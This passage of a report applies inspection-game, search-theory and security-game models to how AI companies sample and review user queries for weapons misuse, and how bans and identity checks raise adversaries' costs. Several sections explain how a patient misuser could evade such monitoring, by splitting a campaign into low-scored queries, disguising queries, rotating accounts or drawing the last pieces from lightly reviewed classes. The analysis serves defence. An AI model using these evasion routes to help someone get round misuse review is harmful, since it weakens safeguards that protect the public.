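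Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider von Stengel's version better suited to arms control than versions in which play continues after a violator is caught. But play does continue for an adversary with many unconnected accounts. In their example, a company can dump truckloads of toxic waste in a river or pay to dispose of them legally. It pays a fine each time the inspector catches it dumping, and may try again the next day. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, the inspector should inspect with probability one half each day until inspections run out, even if there is only one for 20 days.

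The threshold then applies to each act separately. At the base-case values, a reviewer has a 0.5% chance of recognising any one query, so to deter the adversary, losing an account would have to harm them 199 times as much as one answer helps them. Losing an account might do that much harm if it also destroyed months of work, but losing a new one would not.

Commitment changes von Stengel's game in the same way as Maschler's. The inspector announces the same probabilities as before, and the violator obeys until no inspections remain, then violates in every remaining period, up to k times. Commitment helps the inspector because even a caught violation is bad for the inspector. Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a successful one, and b is still 1. Without commitment, the inspector loses 2/3 on average and the violator violates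 in the first period two times out of three. Commitment prevents any violation in the first period and reduces the average loss to 1/3.

The remaining loss comes entirely from the fact that the adversary can see when the inspector runs out of inspections. An AI company can avoid this by promising a review rate instead of a fixed number of reviews, so that the next query always has some chance of review. Von Stengel suggests extending the model to a fixed frequency of inspection, with a public randomising device.

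### How well the games fit AI review

The classic games assume that the violator sees every inspection. An adversary can see a ban or a blocked answer but usually can't tell whether a reviewer has read a query, which helps the company. In the two-period game, a violator who sees the inspection gains 1/3 on average, while Avenhaus and Krieger's formula for hidden inspections gives 0. The inspector can toss a coin to choose the period and will catch the violator half the time. With ten inspections over 100 periods, however, seeing them gives the violator almost no advantage, raising the gain only from 0.800 to 0.802.

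Secrecy matters more if the violator gains from every extra week without detection. Avenhaus describes a facility that receives a thorough inspection at the end of the year and one lighter inspection during it. If both inspections are always accurate and the violator can see the lighter one, the penalty needed for deterrence is half of what the violator would gain in a full year, but it falls to about 37% of that gain if the lighter inspection is hidden. Habitual fare dodgers on Munich's trains and buses often recognised the ticket inspectors in time, which Avenhaus suggests is one reason fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors.

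Reviewers also miss some of the harmful queries they read. Avenhaus and Krieger add missed violations to Dresher's game. They find that if inspections miss so many violations that a violator would profit even from acting during one, the inspector should give every remaining period an equal chance of inspection. With s = 50%, this would apply to a single-query campaign whenever L is less than G. Random sampling at a constant rate is then the best plan, but it does not deter the adversary.

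A more serious difference is the number of users. Most of these models have one inspector and one possible violator. In Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), the violator chooses among many sites that an inspector can't fully cover, which is somewhat like choosing among accounts, but there is still only one potential violator. An AI company has hundreds of millions of users who will never attempt a campaign. If one query in a million is harmful and each takes a minute to read, reviewers who sample all traffic would work about 33,000 hours for each harmful query they recognise. If they read only flagged queries, and one flag in 1,100 is real, they would work about 37 hours. A company that compared only the cost of reading with the value of the next catch would do almost no random sampling, so random sampling needs commitment more than reviewing flagged queries does.

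Adversaries also differ from one another, which weakens Tsebelis's result. The company can't tailor its review rate to each person's gains and losses, so it chooses one rate for a large group, which deters the members with enough to lose. A heavier penalty gives more of them enough to lose, so violations fall even if the company reviews no more than before. Experiments can test whether real people respond this neatly to rates and penalties.

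### False alarms

An innocent user who may lose an account by mistake has less reason to obey the rules. If a is the probability of a false alarm and F is the user's loss from one, obeying is worth −aF instead of zero, and the threshold for P rises to (G + aF)/(G + L). The increase is often small. For example, if L equals G, F is a tenth of G, and 3% of innocent users suffer a false alarm, the threshold rises from 50% to 50.15%.

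False alarms have a larger effect on the inspector. If everyone obeys, any alarm an inspection raises is false, so an inspector who is free to choose would rather not inspect. Avenhaus shows that universal obedience is therefore not an equilibrium if the inspector has not committed to inspecting.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, solve this by having the inspector announce the whole test in advance, including how much evidence it takes to raise an alarm. A more sensitive test catches more violators but also accuses more innocent people. The inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which the other player does at least as well by obeying as by cheating, and in equilibrium that player obeys. Suppose a company can choose among three settings, which catch 40%, 55% and 80% of campaigns and wrongly flag 1%, 3% and 10% of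 innocent users, respectively. With the costs above, the first setting does not deter the adversary and the third flags more innocent users than necessary, so the company should announce the second.

The company needs estimates of G, L and F only to decide what false alarm rate to accept. Once it has set that rate, the best test is the one that misses the fewest campaigns, whatever the adversary's motives. Avenhaus and Okada point out that this is useful in practice because inspectors often can't estimate the payoffs even roughly.

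The timing of an alarm matters in AI review because each week of waiting gives the adversary more answers. Waiting until the last stage to judge all the evidence together would therefore be a poor rule, though an inspector can do so when timing makes no difference. For cases where time matters, Avenhaus and Okada compare the average wait until a false alarm with the average wait until a true one. If a monitor has a 1% chance each week of wrongly flagging an innocent user and a 20% chance each week of detecting a campaign, these waits are 100 weeks and five weeks. The inspector holds the first fixed and makes the second as short as possible.

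*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) concludes that inspectors of nuclear facilities can ignore false alarms when planning inspection dates, because the operator's expected loss from them is very small compared with the gain from cheating. This holds for one operator whose staff can clear up each alarm with the inspector. For an AI service with a billion users, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would mean a million innocent people to investigate, restrict or ban.

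## How review rates should rise with the harm of a query

The calculations so far use one review rate for every query, but some answers would help an adversary far more than others. We can give each query a harm score, h, scaled so that answers totaling 100 are enough to complete a dangerous project. A company would want to review a query with a score of 10 more often than one with a score of 1. How much more often depends on what the adversary knows about the review rates and how they can respond.

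### An adversary who does not react

An adversary who ignores the review rates is like a lost ship, which does not move to avoid the search party. Koopman worked on such problems for the US Navy and wrote up the results in 1946. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) goes through the simplest case, in which an object lies in one of two regions, with known probabilities, and the searcher must divide a fixed length of track between them. The searcher's path is partly random, so new track often crosses water already searched, and the chance of missing an object in a region falls exponentially with the length of track searched there.

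For AI review, the regions become classes of query. Let p_i be the chance that the harm lies in class i, h_i the size of that harm, x_i the effort spent on the class and a_i the effectiveness of that effort. The company wants to maximise the expected harm that it catches,

Σ p_i h_i (1 − e^(−a_i x_i))

while the efforts x_i add up to a fixed budget. If the company has divided its effort well, it can't gain by moving an hour from one class to another. The last hour must therefore catch the same expected harm, k, in every class that gets any review. In class i the last hour catches p_i h_i a_i e^(−a_i x_i), and setting this equal to k gives

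x_i = (1/a_i) ln(p_i h_i a_i / k)

A class gets no effort if the formula gives a negative number for it, and the company chooses k so that the total effort fits the budget. Koopman (1957) treated this problem in the last of three papers on the theory of search.

Review effort rises slowly with harm because harm appears inside a logarithm. In the base case of 200 queries and 50% recognition, the detection formula makes a_i x_i equal to 100 times the review rate. Making a class ten times as harmful therefore adds ln(10)/100, or 2.3 percentage points, to its review rate. Suppose two classes have equal traffic and are equally likely to contain a campaign, but campaigns in one do ten times as much harm. If reviewers can read 2% of the combined traffic, they should read 3.15% of the more dangerous class and 0.85% of the other. This cuts the expected harm from undetected campaigns by about 42% compared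 with reading 2% of each. If they can read only 1% of the combined traffic, they should review only the more dangerous class.

A search plan of this kind is easy to extend. Koopman showed that if a search fails and the searcher then gets more resources, the total effort in each region should be the same as if the larger budget had been available from the start. In the example, a company that doubles its review from 1% to 2% after a year without a catch does not need to discount the review it has already done. It raises the review rate for the dangerous class from 2% to 3.15% and for the other class from zero to 0.85%.

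The exponential form doesn't suit every search. For example, it doesn't suit review by people who make the same mistake every time. De Guenin, in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), thought it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere, and generalised the theory to other detection curves. Koopman's solution, which Stone later generalised, maximises the chance of detection calculated from the searcher's own estimates of where the object is. The actual chance may differ, which is the subject of *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023).

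### An adversary who looks for the weakest class

Relying on the estimates p_i is a weakness if the adversary can choose a class. Suppose the company in the example believes that campaigns in the milder class are nine times as common. Under the search rule, it would then read almost equal shares of the two classes, 2.05% of the dangerous one and 1.95% of the milder one. An adversary who knows this will choose the dangerous class, where success is worth ten times as much and the chance of escape is still 13%.

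In a security game, the defender announces how likely each target is to be protected, and the attacker then picks the target with the best expected payoff. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) addresses problems such as placing air marshals on some of the 27,000 domestic flights that US airlines then flew each day.

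If a single answer does the harm, and the adversary gains what the company loses, class i is worth h_i(1 − s_i r_i) to the adversary. The company wants to make the best available class as poor as it can. It should therefore bring every class it reviews down to the same value, v:

r_i = (1 − v/h_i)/s_i

Classes worth less than v get no review, and the budget determines v. The probabilities p_i no longer appear, because the adversary chooses where the harm occurs.

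Kiekintveld and colleagues' fastest algorithm starts with the most attractive target and covers it until it is no better than the next, then covers both until they are no better than the third. Suppose three equally busy classes of queries have scores of 6, 8 and 10, and reviewers can read 20% of all queries and recognize half of the harmful ones they read. The company then reads 49% of the top class and 11% of the middle one, which makes each worth about 7.6 to the adversary. It reads nothing in the bottom class, which is worth only 6 even without review. Reading 20% of every class would leave the top class worth 9.

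How much a company gains from this depends heavily on the numbers. In one randomly generated security game, *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) found that the best allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage. The reduction in the example is only 16%, partly because the classes are similar and partly because reviewers miss half of the harmful queries they read. Even if they read every query in the top class, it would still be worth 5 to an adversary, and no amount of reading elsewhere would stop the adversary from choosing it. The algorithm also stops once reviewers are reading the whole top class.

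For a campaign of many queries in one class, the company instead equalises h_i e^(−100r_i) across classes in the base case. The rates in the two-class example are again 3.15% and 0.85%, but they no longer depend on how common the company believes campaigns are in each class.

The model can include penalties. In *Audit Games* (2013), the defender chooses a punishment, which lowers the defender's own payoff, and the adversary can stay away. If an adversary who is caught loses 90, deterrence requires a 10% chance of detection for an answer worth 10 and a 1.1% chance for an answer worth 1. With a heavy penalty, the review rate needed for deterrence therefore rises almost in proportion to harm.

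Most security games leave out innocent people, who take up nearly all of a reviewer's day. Models of airport screening are a closer match because they include them. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, modelled an adversary who hides among ordinary passengers, choosing a time, an attack method and a category of passenger to pose as. The screener has several kinds of equipment, each with limited capacity and a different chance of catching each attack. The adversary can't control some traits, such as the risk level assigned by the authorities. An AI company could likewise safely review less from users with a trait that an adversary can't fake, but it shouldn't review less because of a user's style of question, which an adversary can copy.

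### An adversary who divides the harm

In these games the adversary attacks one target, but someone collecting answers can take a little from each class. The rule for the weakest class then fails badly. In the example with scores of 6, 8 and 10, an adversary who can assemble the project from queries with a score of 6 will never have a query reviewed.

A rule that splitting cannot defeat must give the same chance of detection however the adversary divides the total. Write f(h) for the chance that a query with score h escapes, which is 1 − s·r(h). Two queries both escape with probability f(h₁)f(h₂). Splitting is pointless if this equals f(h₁ + h₂), the chance that a single query with the combined score escapes. The function e^(−ch) has this property, and no other function that falls steadily as h rises does. The review rate is therefore

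r(h) = (1 − e^(−ch))/s

and a campaign with total harm H has a detection probability of

P = 1 − e^(−cH)

For a 95% chance of detection at H = 100, c must be about 0.03. If reviewers recognize half of the harmful queries they read, they then need to read 6% of queries with a harm score of 1 and 52% of those with a score of 10. An adversary who sends 100 queries with a score of 1 has the same 95% chance of being detected as one who sends ten with a score of 10. If reviewers instead read 6% of all queries, the adversary who sends ten queries with a score of 10 would have only a 26% chance of being detected.

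Auditors use the same idea in monetary-unit sampling. They draw individual pounds from the accounts and examine the invoice each belongs to, so a £1,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a £100 one, as long as both are small compared with the total. If each pound has a separate small chance of selection, the chance of examining an invoice follows the formula above exactly, with money in place of harm and s = 1.

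Nuclear inspectors have applied the rule for decades. The 1982 safeguards manual of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts material into classes of similar items. Inspectors examine a fraction 1 − β^(x/M) of each class, where x is the number of kilograms in each item, M is the amount whose removal they need to detect, in kilograms, and β is the acceptable chance of missing that removal. In one example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items of 20 kg each, M is 1,500 kg and β is 5%. Inspectors check 470 items, about 4%. To take 1,500 kg, a thief would have to empty 75 items, and the chance that inspectors check none of those is 5%.

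The manual shows that this chance stays the same however a thief divides M among the classes. It also calculates the sample sizes from a game between inspector and thief and gets 479 instead of 470, so the splitting-proof rule is very nearly the best the inspector can do in that game. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) reduces some of the agency's sample sizes while still making the chance independent of how the thief divides M.

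The agency also varies the target with the danger of the material. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a set of training notes, gives a target of 90% detection for 8 kg of plutonium but 50% for 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. In the formula, c per kilogram is about 31 times as high for plutonium as for this uranium-235. An AI company would have to set its targets by harm scores, which nobody has measured as well as physicists have measured plutonium.

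An adversary who needs slightly more than one item holds can lower the risk of detection by taking the rest from a class that is checked less often. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, searched for a thief's best plan at an invented but realistic uranium plant. The thief needs slightly more enriched uranium than one cylinder holds. Taking it from two cylinders would carry a detection risk of about 17%. The thief instead takes nearly all of one cylinder and makes up the difference from depleted uranium, which inspectors check less often, and this lowers the risk to 11.2%. An adversary collecting answers from an AI could likewise get the last of what they need from a class of queries with a low harm score.

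Broad classes are a larger problem. The IAEA's formula assumes that all the items in a class weigh the same. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) calls this assumption generally invalid to some extent. If a company treats every query in a mixed class as a 5, it reads 28% of them. An adversary who picks only the queries that should be rated 10 needs just ten of them, and the chance of detection is 78% instead of the 95% the company intended.

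| | Search rule | Weakest-class rule | Splitting-proof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary does | Ignores the review rates | Sees the rates and picks one class | Combines queries from any classes |
| What the company achieves | Catches the most expected harm | Minimises the worst case | Gives equal total harm equal detection |
| Formula | x = (1/a) ln(pha/k) | r = (1 − v/h)/s | r = (1 − e^(−ch))/s |
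| Effect of ten times the harm, in the examples | 2.3 points more review | All the review goes to the worse class | 52% review in place of 6% |
| Review of the mildest classes | None below a threshold | None below v | Always some |

Patient adversaries are the most able to combine queries, so the splitting-proof rule is the natural starting point. It also requires the most review of the three rules, because it applies review to every class of query.

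### Where sampling runs out

The review rate can't exceed 100%. Under the splitting-proof rule it gets there when 1 − e^(−ch) equals s, at a score of

h = −ln(1 − s)/c

With 50% recognition and the 95% target, the limit is about 23. Reviewers would miss too many queries above that score even if they read every one, so the company must block the answers to those queries before release or give them only to vetted users.

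Auditors face a similar limit. In one common method, they select individual pounds at a fixed interval and examine the items that contain them. *Selection*, the documentation of an auditing program, notes that any item larger than the interval is certain to be picked. Examining that item may settle whether it is correct, whereas a reviewer who is certain to read a harmful query still has only an even chance of recognising it.

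The limit rises with better recognition, from 12 when s is 30% to 77 when s is 90%. A second, fully independent reader for every query would double it from 23 to 46. For an answer that completes a project by itself, with a score of 100, reviewers would need to read every such query and recognise 95% of them.

These rates affect innocent specialists first. If a virologist asks ten legitimate questions that each score 10, a reviewer will almost certainly read at least one. Vetting such users spares them much of the scrutiny and frees reviewers to check accounts the company knows less about.

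### When the harm scores are wrong

The splitting-proof rule assumes that harm adds up, but the last missing piece may matter most. Suppose a project needs ten answers, each nearly useless without the other nine, and completing it does harm of 100. If the company scores each answer as a 1, the campaign totals 10 and has only a 26% chance of detection. Scoring each answer as a 10 restores the 95% chance, but the company would then have to read half of the queries from people who innocently ask for one piece. It could instead score each query by what it adds to the answers the account already has. The tenth answer would then score about 90, far above the limit for sampling, so the company would have to block it. This works only if the company can see the earlier nine, and an adversary with several accounts can hide them. Adding scores also overstates the harm of repeated answers, since five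 explanations of one step help little more than the best of them.

An adversary can also disguise a query to lower its score. If ten queries each score 1 instead of the 10 they deserve, the chance of detection again falls from 95% to 26%, and a query that scores zero gets no review. Low-scoring traffic therefore needs a minimum review rate. For a 50% chance of catching a campaign of 200 queries that all score zero, reviewers must read about 0.7% of that traffic, assuming they recognise half of the harmful queries they read. If the disguise also means they recognise only 20%, the chance drops to 24%.

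Other fields keep a minimum for similar reasons. The IAEA's manual recommends at least three precise measurements in every class, even where the formula asks for fewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people understand research done by AI, adds some random audits to those chosen by risk so that auditors can follow trends. It calculates that 17 random audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 1% would fail, they would find one about 16% of the time, so auditors must rely more on signs of risk.

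*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) gives another reason not to follow suspicion too closely. It considers inspectors who want to find the one terrorist in a group of passengers with the fewest checks, and who select people at random and may select the same person again. If they select people in proportion to suspicion, they need as many checks on average as if they ignored suspicion, because they keep stopping the same suspicious but innocent people. The best plan is to select people in proportion to the square root of suspicion, so someone 100 times as suspicious gets ten times as many checks and no passenger's chance of inspection falls to zero. If the chance that a check would recognize the terrorist varies between passengers, the inspectors divide each passenger's suspicion by that chance before taking the root.

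A company that records which queries it has reviewed avoids this waste, but it may still send the same few specialists' accounts back to reviewers month after month. The square-root rule is a useful warning against this repetition.

Harm scores also need adjusting once the adversary has some of the answers, because later review cannot take them back. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a related argument about checking AI answers for errors: priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, what is at stake, what the check costs and whether stepping in can still help. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as ranking by all four factors. On a second measure, the four-factor ranking did better at every review budget, given the test's assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on. For a campaign, the score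 used in later review should be the harm that a ban, a warning or a police referral could still prevent.

### How many reviewers this takes

The earlier traffic figures give a rough idea of the staff required. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a first classifier flags about 2.5 million, and a second monitor clears all but 27,000. The split below of those 27,000 by harm score is invented, as are the reading times. Higher-scoring queries take ten minutes because the reviewer has to read the surrounding conversation. The company blocks anything with a score above 23.

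| Queries a day | Harm score | Review rate | Read each day | Minutes each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,475,000 | Cleared by the second monitor | 0.7% | 17,300 | 2 | 72 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 5.9% | 1,180 | 10 | 25 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 51.8% | 3,110 | 10 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 90.1% | 900 | 10 | 19 |

That makes about 180 people on duty each day, or about 250 on the payroll if each works five days in seven, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. A company with a billion users could afford this. Two-fifths of the effort goes to messages the second monitor has already cleared, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut there first.

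The number of reviewers needed is sensitive to the detection target. If the company wants 95% detection by 50 units of harm, the highest score at which it can rely on sampling falls to about 12, so it must also block queries with a score of 20. Even with those queries blocked, reviewing the remaining scored queries takes 161 reviewers, up from 108.

Reviewers also differ in which queries they can judge. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each inspector can examine only some targets, since a human auditor may lack the expertise or authority for the others. Suppose half of the work on scored queries needs biologists, enough to occupy 54 of them, and the company has only 30. If they spread their time evenly, a biological campaign with total harm of 100 faces about an 80% chance of detection, and adding reviewers trained in computer security would not raise it.

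In practice, the size of the review staff often determines the threshold for a flag. Nearly all flags fall on innocent users, so Pramod and colleagues set the threshold using harmless traffic alone. At every threshold, some monitors may flag more innocent traffic than the reviewers can read.

The first classifier does not flag the other 2.4975 billion messages a day, so the 180 reviewers never see them. Another 52 people, spending a minute on each message, could read a random 25,000 of them a day. If the classifier flagged none of a campaign's 200 queries, this random review would have a 0.1% chance of detecting the campaign. About once in 400 days, at the error rates assumed here, those 52 people would read a harmful message that the classifier had missed, and they would recognise it as harmful half the time.

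## Models of what a ban costs in delay and risk

If an adversary can replace a banned account, deterrence depends on how many bans they receive and how much time or money they lose to each one.

### The price of a new account

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, priced bans in money. The adversary is a propagandist who needs a great many short social media posts, and who can either pay people to write them or pay people to check posts that a language model has written. If the company that runs the model closes the propagandist's account, the propagandist opens a new one and carries on. On average, N usable posts then cost the smaller of

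Nw/y and (N/u)(w/(ay) + i + rsB)

The first expression is the cost of human writers, where w is the hourly wage and y is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. In the second, u is the usable share of the model's outputs, a is how many times faster a person can check a post than write one, and i is the cost of running the model for one output. The chance that the company detects any one output is rs, as before, and B is the cost of each ban. Dividing by u accounts for the outputs the propagandist throws away, which the company can also detect.

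Musser sets B, the loss from each ban, at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average, and calls this perhaps generous. The wages come from press reports on Russian operations. At the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker takes four minutes to write a post and 40 seconds to check one. If three outputs in four are usable, each output saves about 2 minutes 20 seconds of work. A ban takes up 75 minutes, which cancels the saving from about 32 outputs, so the propagandist will go back to human writers only if bans come more often than once every 32 outputs, a detection rate of about 3% per output. When Musser lets all the values vary, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%.

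The value of better detection therefore depends on the starting rate. Below about 0.1% per output, better detection hardly changes the propagandist's costs. Between 0.1% and 1% it raises them noticeably, though at the base-case rate of 0.5% the propagandist still keeps about five-sixths of the saving. Somewhere between 1% and 10% the propagandist stops using the model, and further improvement adds nothing.

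The formula multiplies rs by B, so doubling the cost of a ban has the same effect as doubling the detection rate. If B is zero, no detection rate deters anyone. Even a modest fee can raise B enough to matter. In 2023, access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost $20 a month. A propagandist who had to pay that again after each ban would have lost about $27 per ban instead of $7. Musser calculates that the propagandist would have switched to the free but less reliable GPT-3.5 once the detection rate passed 0.09%.

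A rival model that anyone can download and run unmonitored limits how much monitoring can add to a propagandist's costs. Suppose the monitored model produces usable posts 75% of the time. If the only alternative is human writers, monitoring can add up to about $3 million to the cost of ten million posts. If a downloadable model produces usable posts 70% of the time, the maximum falls to about $740,000, because the propagandist will switch before paying more.

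A banned propagandist can always hire writers, but someone who wants help with a weapon usually can't hire an expert. Wages are therefore a poor measure of how much a ban hinders the person seeking weapons help, and the delay it causes is a better one.

### A safety case measured in time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that took part in the work, summarised it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which describes the quantity to be estimated as how much the safeguards "slow down bad actors".

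The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. A red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. Each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent.

The developer lets testers keep their accounts during the test, because testers who repeatedly lost them would spend less time looking for weaknesses. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. To set the amount of added time, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks and back into the service, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer needs to run this second test only once for each set of identity checks.

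The next ingredient is a time-cost curve, p(t), the chance that somebody who spends time t on the project succeeds. There are three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with the assistant but no safeguards, and p_post with both. A "willingness to pay" distribution, f(t), describes how much time people are prepared to spend. If there are K attempts a year and each success does damage D, the yearly risk is

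R = KD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the assistant's uplift, here measured as added harm, is R_post − R_none. The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, evidently a misprint for p_none. Taken literally, it would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one, and any safeguard that worked would make the uplift negative.

Red-team results enter through one equation. Let j be a number of requests (Clymer and colleagues call it r), Q the number a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(j) the total time spent getting round the safeguards for those j requests, bans included. Then

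p_post(j/Q + E(j)) = p_pre(j/Q)

In this model, someone with j answers is as far along as they would have been without safeguards, but got there E(j) later. Safeguards reduce risk only because some people run out of patience before they finish.

### How much longer a campaign takes

In the example, experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day, since the rest of the project takes up their time. At that pace, a campaign of 200 queries lasts 67 days. Suppose that every recognised query leads to an immediate ban, that each ban costs d days, and that the company can't connect one account with the next. The average length of the campaign is then

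(n/Q)(1 + rsQd)

With rs at 0.5%, the adversary can expect one ban. If each ban delays the campaign by five days, an assumed figure, the campaign takes 72 days, about 7% longer than it would without bans. With rs at 5%, the adversary can expect ten bans, which add 50 days, or 75%. The detection probability P is then above 99.99%, but an adversary who keeps going still finishes in under four months.

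| Time lost per ban | Campaign length with one ban | Campaign length with ten bans |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (the middle of Musser's range) | 67 days | 67 days |
| 5 days | 72 days | 117 days |
| 30 days | 97 days | 367 days |
| 90 days | 157 days | 967 days |

The proportional delay, rsQd, depends on the adversary's pace but not on the length of the campaign. An adversary who needs 400 queries instead of 200 meets twice as many bans over twice as many days. At one query a day, the five-day ban adds only 2.5% to a campaign that takes 200 days.

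These are averages. At the base-case rate, 37% of campaigns incur no bans and 26% incur two or more. The five-day figure could also be too high or too low. An adversary may be able to do other work while locked out, and one with a spare account loses almost nothing. But a detection may show the developer how the adversary got past its safeguards. In the safety case, the developer retrains its models on such discoveries every 24 hours, so the adversary might need a new method as well as a new account.

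How far a delay lowers the risk depends on f(t). If the number of people still willing to continue halves every 60 days, a 50-day delay cuts the number who finish by 44%, and a five-day delay cuts it by 6%. If the number halves only once a year, the same delays cut it by 9% and 1%. Patient adversaries belong to the second group, and even ten bans do little to stop them unless each ban delays them by far more than five days.

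### When the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse, in which somebody discovers a method that gets past the safeguards on every request. Risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because the people it helped still needed months to finish their projects. The safety case gives the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so in the simulation the developer acts in time.

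The three months came from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary, so neither figure is a measurement. They add that a month would be too slow if the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm within days. Even at three answers a day, an adversary could get 90 of the base case's 200 answers in a month, so one who was already halfway through would almost finish. The simulation also assumes that news of the method changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing, but a patient adversary could wait for such news before starting.

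### Assumptions that a patient adversary breaks

Clymer and colleagues write that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. Making them conservative for a patient adversary would require some large adjustments.

Their adversary is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. They want the red team to be more skilled on average than that novice, which makes the test cautious for novices, but it provides no assurance about a trained and well-funded group.

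The model also fixes in advance how long each person is willing to spend. Real people can reconsider after every ban, and their decision probably depends on how far they have got. Somebody banned after ten queries may give up, but for somebody who has 150 of the 200 answers and is 17 days from the end, five more days is a small delay. Bans therefore deter most at the start of a campaign, when its purpose is hardest to recognise.

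Time is the only burden on the adversary that the model includes. The hypothetical developer's safeguards include reporting to the police, but the equations have no separate term for fear of arrest or the deterrent effect of punishment.

Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. If ten answers were enough, five-day bans would delay the adversary by only six hours on average at the base-case rate.

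### Identity checks

The most direct way to make a ban a bigger setback is to make a second account hard to get. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt in January 2024, proposes this for biology. An AI company would remove the biology most relevant to weapons from its ordinary model and offer it in a separate service, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had submitted something like a passport. The passport would make it hard to hold two accounts and possible to prosecute the holder. Experts would read the most suspicious queries, and perhaps a few from every user. The company would permanently ban any customer caught seeking help with a weapon and refer them to the FBI.

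In Greenblatt's worked example, experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, monitoring software places a skilled adversary's query in that group 5% of the time, and the project needs 100 queries. Using the formula for P with rs at 5%, the chance of catching the adversary before the end is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If a passport requirement keeps a banned adversary from returning, the first detection ends the campaign, and only six adversaries in 1,000 get through. If the adversary can return with a new account after a five-day delay, the same monitoring only lengthens the campaign by 75%, from 33 days to 58.

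With 200 adversaries, even a 99.4% chance of stopping each one would let about one through. To address this, Greenblatt proposes that if more than three investigations are open at once, the company should either close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

Greenblatt's plan for biology also depends on a weapon taking hundreds of queries or more to develop. The proposal for cybercrime is looser. The model in general use would have the relevant skills, and a company might not be able to demand passports from everyone, so its bans would be weak. The company would instead estimate the total damage from all users and introduce identity checks if the damage grew too large.

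*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Its defence follows each user over time, which works only if the user keeps the same account. The paper therefore suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts less convenient. Weak checks add little. The University of Cambridge tracks the cost of verifying a fake account on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms, and Min (2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*.

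AI companies now ask some users for more than a phone number. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let a government ID verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Singh in the *Business Standard*. For an adversary with only one usable ID, that rule corresponds to the last row of the table. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets a stricter rule. A person can only ever verify one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. But people who fail the check keep whatever access they already had, so it adds to the delay and risk of a ban only for products that require verification.

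Nobody has good figures for how much such checks reduce harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected harm from a publicly available model by a single number, which is below 1 when access is restricted. They chose the values as illustrations and describe the evidence on this point as the weakest in their cyber model.

### Innocent users and laxer rivals

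An identity check usually takes under five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, so it delays honest customers very little. A wrongful ban does them more harm. Suppose that experts read a random 0.1% of a biology student's queries and misjudge 1% of those they read. A student who asks 1,000 questions then has about a 1% chance of a wrongful ban, and a higher chance if the work looks suspicious. If each person can have only one account, a wrongly banned student is shut out just as an adversary would be.

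In the LessWrong comments on Greenblatt's proposal, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, one reader imagines being a student who works on viruses for vaccines. After a ban, the student would move to a competitor with weaker safeguards and might pay more for it. Companies would then have a reason to overlook risks to win customers. The adversary could move to the same competitor, so the strict company would lose business without preventing much harm.

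The evidence for this is thin so far. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum post from August 2025, a customer who passed the identity check but still lacked access wrote that they had to look at competitors. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who verified themselves with Russian documents. Neither source shows how many customers leave, or whether those who do choose a laxer service.

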